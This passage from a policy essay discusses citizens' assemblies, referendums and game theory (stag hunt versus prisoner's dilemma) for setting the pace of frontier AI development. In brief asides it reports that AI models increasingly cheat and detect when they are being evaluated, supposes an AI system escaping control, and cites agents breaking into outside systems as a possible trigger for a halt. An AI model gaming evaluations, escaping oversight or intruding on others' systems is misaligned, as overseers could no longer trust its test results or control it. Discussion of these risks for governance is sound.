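Oregon combines a mini-public with a referendum. Under its Citizens' Initiative Review, organisers choose 20 to 24 voters by lot to spend up to five days studying one measure on the upcoming ballot. The panellists question supporters, opponents and neutral experts, then write a one-page statement of the facts they think voters should know and the best arguments on each side. The state prints the page in the official pamphlet it sends to voters.

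The review improves what voters know, but the panel can't change the measure to add a middle option that the drafters left out. If the measure were a complete halt to frontier training, voters would still have to answer yes or no to the halt, even if panellists pointed out that a slowdown was possible.

Reading a Citizens' Initiative Review statement does seem to affect what voters know and how they intend to vote. In an online experiment reported in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018) showed some voters the statement on a measure that would impose longer minimum prison sentences for some repeat offenders. Those who read it knew more about the measure, weighed the competing values differently and were less likely to support it than those who did not. A telephone survey gave more mixed results. Már and Gastil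 (2020), in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning*, found that such statements can correct voters' factual beliefs even when the facts are awkward for their own side.

The effect on election results is harder to see, because many voters never read the page. The panel on prison sentences opposed the measure by 21 to 3, but about 57 per cent of Oregon's voters passed it. The other panel that year narrowly supported licensed shops for medical cannabis, but voters rejected them. The statements may still have had some influence, since both results might have been more lopsided without them. In 2014 a measure to label GM food failed by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million, after the panel split 11 to 9 against it. With a margin that small, a few readers who changed their minds could have decided the result, though nobody can show that they did.

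### When governments did what people asked

Results were most secure where the law required the authorities to follow them. The Swiss votes changed the constitution, so officials had to comply. The Cambridge board only gave advice, but the council itself had stopped the research and needed a way to end the dispute. The French government had no such need, and it had already scheduled the 5G auction. A halt would have delayed the income and annoyed the telephone companies. Sweden's parties kept their promise while it only required them to set a distant date.

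Compromises survived under different methods. Swiss voters got one through a separate yes-or-no question, and the Cambridge board wrote one itself. A compromise did not require offering more than two options, and in Sweden, offering more than two did not give voters a clear choice between different policies. It mattered more whether someone had an interest in proposing a real compromise. At Kaiseraugst, a campaign group thought it could win a pause more easily than a ban, and the pause received about 7 points more support.

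### Where the comparison with AI fails

Swiss officials could stop a reactor by refusing it a licence, but most electorates have no frontier AI developer in their jurisdiction to stop. Where there are developers, their small number would make a moratorium easier to enforce, because inspectors could monitor a few very large data centres more easily than they could check every field for GM seed. But each company has far more money at stake than a Swiss farmer did, and more to spend on defeating or shortening a moratorium.

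Rivalry between states makes a larger difference. The Swiss campaign against the GM moratorium argued that development would continue in the rest of the world. It did, but the moratorium still achieved its purpose of keeping GM crops out of Swiss fields. Sweden could likewise close a reactor without worrying that another country would overtake it by building one. A country that halts frontier training alone gets much less protection, since an AI system that escapes control abroad could do damage everywhere. It also risks falling behind in a technology with military uses. None of the seven cases shows whether voters would accept a halt under those conditions or insist that a rival stop too.

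The nuclear example is only partly reassuring, even for nuclear power, because a Swiss moratorium could not prevent an accident in France or the Soviet Union. Voters accepted it after Chernobyl showed them that fallout crosses borders, perhaps because they thought reducing the risk at home was still worthwhile. A supporter of a unilateral AI pause could make the same argument if accidents at home were the main danger, but the argument is weaker if the main danger is that someone in any country builds a system nobody can control.

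The older technologies also developed slowly enough for the public to keep up. A nuclear plant takes years to plan and build, so a ten-year halt on licences prevented perhaps one or two plants in Switzerland. Reactors also changed little, and one in 2000 was much like one in 1990. The nuclear moratorium could define a new plant simply as one without a building permit by 30 September 1986. New techniques that its drafters had not foreseen caused problems for the GM moratorium, but only after more than a decade. A definition of what to halt in frontier AI can go out of date within months.

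Even the quickest of these processes might be too slow. The Cambridge moratorium lasted about seven months and the French convention met for nine, while Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents covered only the next six to twelve months. A halt during the discussions, as in Cambridge, would remove the time pressure, but someone would have to agree to it before the public had answered. Swiss campaigners launched their campaign for a nuclear moratorium in 1986, and the vote took place in 1990. If a campaign for the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter took as long, people would vote in 2027 on whether to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

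## The case for and against a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

A national vote on a pause would bind only the country that held it. In September 2026 the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They think the assembly could slow frontier development, something they think slogans cannot do, because it could give rivals grounds to trust one another.

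### Why the race might be a stag hunt

Their argument starts from two races, one between American AI companies and one between the United States and China. Each country fears that slowing down first would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials use China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so if the race between the countries ended, the companies would lose their best excuse for racing each other.

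Landemore and Tang think these races are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, which comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. All of them would rather share the stag, so they leave only if they stop trusting the others to stay. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing alone.

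The table gives invented payoffs for one side, with higher numbers being better.

| Your choice | Your rival's choice | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Pace | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Pace | Race | 1 | 1 |

A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt differ here only in whether a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, points out that a prisoner's dilemma has just one equilibrium (an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice), in which both sides race. A stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which both slow down. The essay shows that one technology can produce both games. If building nuclear weapons costs 1, and a country that builds them alone takes 2 from its rival, each country does better by building. But once both have the weapons, deciding whether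 to use them can be a stag hunt, because each prefers restraint as long as the other holds back.

A stag hunt requires more trust the worse it is to be left behind. Suppose you think your rival will pace with probability *p*. In the table, pacing gives you 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing gives you 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better if *p* is above one half. If pacing alone scored −5 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above seven-eighths. A government that thought falling behind would be a disaster would therefore want to be nearly certain that its rival would pace too, even if it preferred a joint slowdown.

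### If the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more than pacing whatever *p* is. If Washington learned that China was keeping its promise, it would learn only that it could now take a lead, so even a perfectly trusted witness could not bring about a slowdown alone. Someone would also have to make racing less attractive, for example by cutting off a cheat's supply of chips. With the payoffs in the table, a penalty of just over one point would be enough if inspectors caught every violation, but it would have to be just over two points if they caught half.

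Landemore and Tang say a stag hunt can be solved without coercion or a single world power. That conclusion does not follow if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, at least when each side chooses only once. Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can punish a cheat by racing again, and a good witness would help them do so. But this works only if nobody can gain a permanent advantage before the others respond, and many people fear that advanced AI would provide such an advantage.

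One side can also prevent a slowdown that the other wants. If America prefers a lead to a shared slowdown and China prefers the reverse, America will race, and China will race too because it expects America to.

Public statements are a poor guide to which game the countries are in, because in both games each side prefers joint restraint to a joint race. The games differ in what a government would do if it were sure the other would hold back. Trump, who thinks that whoever wins AI wins, would probably race against a rival who had stopped. Amodei sounds more like someone who would hold back if others did but doubts that they will. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) highlights his essay's caveat that companies in democracies cannot slow down by more than America's lead over China.

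The stag hunt is more plausible among the companies, several of whose heads quickly agreed that they should pace the frontier. Their past behaviour fits either game, though. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece, says that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds for when a model calls for caution, then moved them as competition grew. They may have done so because they stopped trusting the others to hold back, or because they had always preferred to race. Eunews also reports that David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. If they are in a stag hunt, that permission is of little use, because each company benefits from restraint only when the others join in.

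### Who could be the witness

Landemore and Tang say that trust requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could report whether a company was keeping to its pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so their reports could not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly independent of companies and governments is meant to provide a witness whom all sides believe.

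An assembly chosen by lot could set the thresholds or choose the inspectors, but specialists would have to inspect the data centres. These specialists would face the same problems as today's evaluators. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to a model and reach its usage limit before they can test thoroughly. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn when someone is evaluating them. Better access would solve the first problem but not the second. The inspectors could therefore be more confident about how much computing power a company was using than about the safety of its models.

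Governments may not admit inspectors. Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. If Chatham House is right, more trustworthy inspectors would not help much, because China objects to what they would see. Inspectors who only counted chips and measured electricity use might be more acceptable, though they would miss improvements in algorithms.

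Other institutions could also do the job. The Frontier Act would put outside evaluators in companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) raises the question of who would license and pay such auditors, and quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, saying that testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. American companies might trust auditors licensed by their own government, but Beijing probably would not. The Business Times' *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* suggests that Singapore could bring the parties together and serve as a testing ground for verification. Singapore has diplomats and engineers, which an assembly would lack, but an assembly would have a better claim to speak for the people the decision affects. The two might therefore work well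 together, with assembly members setting the limits and a neutral country hosting the inspectors.

Governments might not trust a citizens' assembly even if it were independent of them. In an assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population, about 170 members would be Chinese and about 40 American. The US government might see the assembly as stacked against it, while other governments might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. Giving the two countries equal numbers of members would ease the American concern but make the assembly less representative.

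### Plans for asking the world

The idea of a citizens' assembly on AI is older than the current argument about pacing. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) imagined a global assembly that would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies wrote specific policies. They wanted the United Nations to commission the global assembly.

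In August 2026, Landemore set out a faster plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would still prefer to begin with meetings in as many countries as possible but thinks there may not be time, so her plan has three stages, each slower and more demanding than the one before.

| Stage | What people would do | When it would produce a text |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation run by AI | Tell a chatbot what they want from AI and what it should never do | Within months |
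| Online deliberation | Discuss and revise the draft with one another, with AI facilitators | Later, but still fairly quickly |
| Citizens' assemblies | Meet locally and nationally, then send results to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text | After several years |

If time ran out early, the world would at least have the first draft. Landemore wants the AI companies to run the consultation because nobody else can reach as many people at once as they can through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. Her precedent for the online stage is a 2022 Meta forum where nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality.

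She admits that even a huge number of users may not represent humanity, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the constitutions out. The comparison is less reassuring for a decision about the pace of AI, because countries could still extend the vote decades late, whereas nobody could reverse a decision to carry on if it led to AI that people could not control.

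Landemore also worries that nobody could see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. If a single model wrote the draft, the only explanation would come from the company that built it. Several models could debate the text and leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but a few companies would still control them all. She relies on people arguing with one another in the later stages to catch what the models missed.

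A consultation on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would also miss most people in mainland China, where none of the three is officially available. China is one of the two countries that have to trust the result, and later stages might not fill this gap in time. Landemore invites Chinese technology leaders to take part, but their companies would then control the Chinese half of the process. The September proposal calls for independence from the laboratories, which the August plan cannot provide until its slowest stage.

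The August plan would also need a question about speed before it could help set a pace. Landemore suggests asking what people want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Someone could answer all three without saying how fast companies should train new models.

Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that began in New York in September 2024 with backing from countries including Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. It would deal with climate first and begin discussing AI in early 2026. Patel directs the assembly and Wilson's organisation is helping to set it up, so they are making a case for their own project. They argue that rivalry between states pushes safety and the public aside, and that national rules come too late because they respond only after harm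 has happened. None of the three backers they name is a leader in frontier AI, though this may help the assembly stay neutral.

Patel and Wilson drew on *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, an options paper that Connected by Data produced with two partners. The paper sets out five designs for AI governance in general, and the right-hand column below applies them to the pace of AI.

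| Design | A possible use for decisions about pace |
|---|---|
| Public review of AI summits and scientific reports | Judging whether governments have responded to new evidence of danger |
| Independent global assembly | Writing limits meant for every country |
| Dialogues held around the world | Finding out where views on speed differ |
| Online process that collects ideas from large numbers of people | Proposing and rating many possible limits |
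| AI topics added to other deliberations | Considering one effect of the pace, such as job losses |

Only the independent global assembly resembles the witness in Landemore and Tang's argument. But the public review could start sooner, because summits and scientific reports already exist and officials follow them. The review would suit a government that wanted advice on whether the danger had grown, and it would not require the US and Chinese governments to accept a new body.

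### Whether members could be quick and expert enough

A global assembly would take years, which is too slow for the dangers that Amodei fears within months. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* replies that discussion may slow things down "just enough" to reach legitimate decisions that take safety into account. That is a good reason for a government to wait before it decides, but it gives a company no reason to stop training in the meantime.

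Xiyue gives a more practical answer in an August 2026 forum post. An assembly is too slow to choose the response to an emergency, but it can decide in advance what officials may do in one. It might, for example, let a regulator stop one company's training for up to 30 days after a serious incident, provided the regulator published its reasons within a week. Officials could then act the same day, and an assembly could later review whether they had stayed within the limits.

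This answer only helps if the assembly finishes before the emergency, which is a reason to start with national assemblies. A country with frontier developers could hold one over a few weekends and set limits for its own regulator. A national assembly could finish in time, though it would not reassure foreign rivals as a global one might.

The strength of the objection that the subject is too technical also depends on what members have to do. They could leave technical diagnosis to specialists, as Xiyue suggests, and decide only how much risk to accept, but experts disagree about how large the risk is. If some experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and others at one in five, a rule to stop above one in a hundred doesn't determine whether to stop. Members could still decide who has to prove what when experts disagree, and whether developers may continue in the meantime.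 Those are judgements about fairness and caution, which specialists have no special authority to make.

More time to learn would help too. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council that would include 100 people from across the United States. They would study AI for three months, then serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models to follow. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, handled a technical subject in months, and Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) notes that its safeguards for DNA research closely resembled what scientists had recommended. This could mean the residents understood the science well, or that they mostly followed the scientists.

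### Who sets the question

The American council would select constitutions from a pool that includes drafts by AI laboratories, rather than write its own. Experts in government and industry would compile its training material. Even members who understood the drafts thoroughly might be unable to choose a principle that no drafter had wanted. If the three months of teaching were one-sided, they would strengthen the organisers' influence.

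The 2023 proposal has a partial safeguard, because the United Nations would commission the assembly while separate groups designed and ran it. Former members of other assemblies would help govern it, with a balance between richer and poorer countries. But the designers would include leaders in AI, whose companies have a lot to lose from a slower pace. The September 2026 proposal is better on this point. However, anyone who pays for an assembly can influence it, and independence from both companies and governments would rule out the richest funders.

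A question that let an assembly choose only between slowing AI down and carrying on would exclude positions like Tang's. In a Japanese television interview reproduced in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang argued that tools known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power that would have gone into forms of AI "even further beyond our understanding than rockets" should go to the safe areas instead.

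Members could avoid that trap if the rules let them change the question, add options and call their own witnesses. The organisers would then have less control over the result. A government that asked about emergency powers might receive a recommendation to stop training immediately. Governments that fear such an answer may prefer not to convene an assembly.

### Who has to act on the answer

The text from Landemore's three-stage process would not bind the United States or China. She expects it to have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments cite against those who break it. She concedes that many of its signatories violate it daily. She also says that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable arrangements for buying chips. Losing those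 arrangements could worry a country that depends on foreign chips, but the United States would be hard to threaten this way because it is home to the leading chip designers.

Reputation also works slowly. The Declaration gained its influence over decades, and Landemore's reason for hurrying is that AI may not allow that long.

In the United States, recommendations on pace would have to get past a president who rejects pacing. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overturning a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin expects that to be hard at today's level of concern, but he sees chances for narrower bipartisan measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory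 incident reporting. An American assembly could make it easier for some Republicans to support these measures. A global assembly might have the opposite effect, since most Republican voters want America to regulate AI independently.

An assembly that has finished its work also has nobody to defend it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and discussion, and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Parties, unions and campaign groups can punish a government at the next election, which an assembly of 100 strangers cannot do once it has disbanded. Patel and Wilson try to address this by attaching their assembly to institutions that can use its results and by working with social movements. The movements would give it supporters but could also make it look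 partisan.

A government could accept limited obligations to the assembly while keeping its power to decide. Before the first meeting, it could promise to answer every recommendation by a fixed date, publish its reasons for rejecting any of them, and introduce a bill to enact those it accepts. These promises would not compel it to slow AI down, but they would at least make ignoring the assembly more embarrassing. France's proposed 5G moratorium suggests that a general promise leaves a government too much room to ignore recommendations.

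### "Pause or not?" and a more detailed remit

Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how people may judge different proposals. An assembly asked only whether to pause frontier training would have much the same limitation, although its members would be better informed.

Suppose 60 of 100 members voted for a pause, but 35 of them wanted six months and 25 wanted a halt without a time limit. A majority would have supported a pause, but only 25 members would have supported extending it beyond six months. When the six months ended, the government would have to guess what the assembly wanted, and companies and campaigners would each say the vote supported their position.

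The alternative is to ask what should trigger a halt, what limits should apply before then, and what developers must show before they resume.

| What the government would learn | "Pause or not?" | Triggers, limits and conditions for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Whether members want a halt now | Yes | Only if they may recommend one |
| What should start a later halt | No | An incident, a test result or a level of computing power |
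| What officials may do in an emergency | No | How long they may stop training, and what they must publish |
| When training may resume | No | The evidence required and who judges it |
| What it could put into a bill | One principle, with the details left to officials | Most of the instructions for drafting one |
| How easily it could evade the result | It could call a weak measure a "pause" | It could adopt the easy parts and drop the rest |

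Members might recommend, for example, that a company stop training if its agents break into an outside organisation's systems, and resume only when independent inspectors confirm that the fault is gone. A legislature could turn this into law without guessing what the public had meant. Wiblin similarly suggests that Congress could require companies to protect their model weights from theft by the Chinese government before they train more powerful models.

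The detailed remit also suits the stag hunt better, because the parties can check on one another only if they know what each has agreed to do. Inspectors can check a limit on computing power or a ban on a certain kind of training, but they cannot check "a pause" until someone decides which training counts. An American and a Chinese assembly could each vote to pause, and the two governments could still accuse each other of cheating because they had defined the word differently.

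But members could answer a yes-or-no question sooner, the public would understand the result, and a government that had promised to follow it would find it harder to adopt only the parts it liked. With triggers for a pause, companies could lobby over each one or train a model to stay just below it. If a country had already written a detailed law, a yes-or-no question about that text would be the right one.

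Asking about triggers can favour one side, because it suggests that training should continue until something goes wrong. Krueger, who wants an immediate moratorium, would reject that premise, and someone who opposes all limits would reject the search for triggers. An organiser could first let members decide whether training should continue while they work out the rules. At the end, members could vote privately between their package and an immediate halt, and then between their package and the present pace. If the package won both votes, the government would have a written proposal and know that a majority preferred it to either simpler option.
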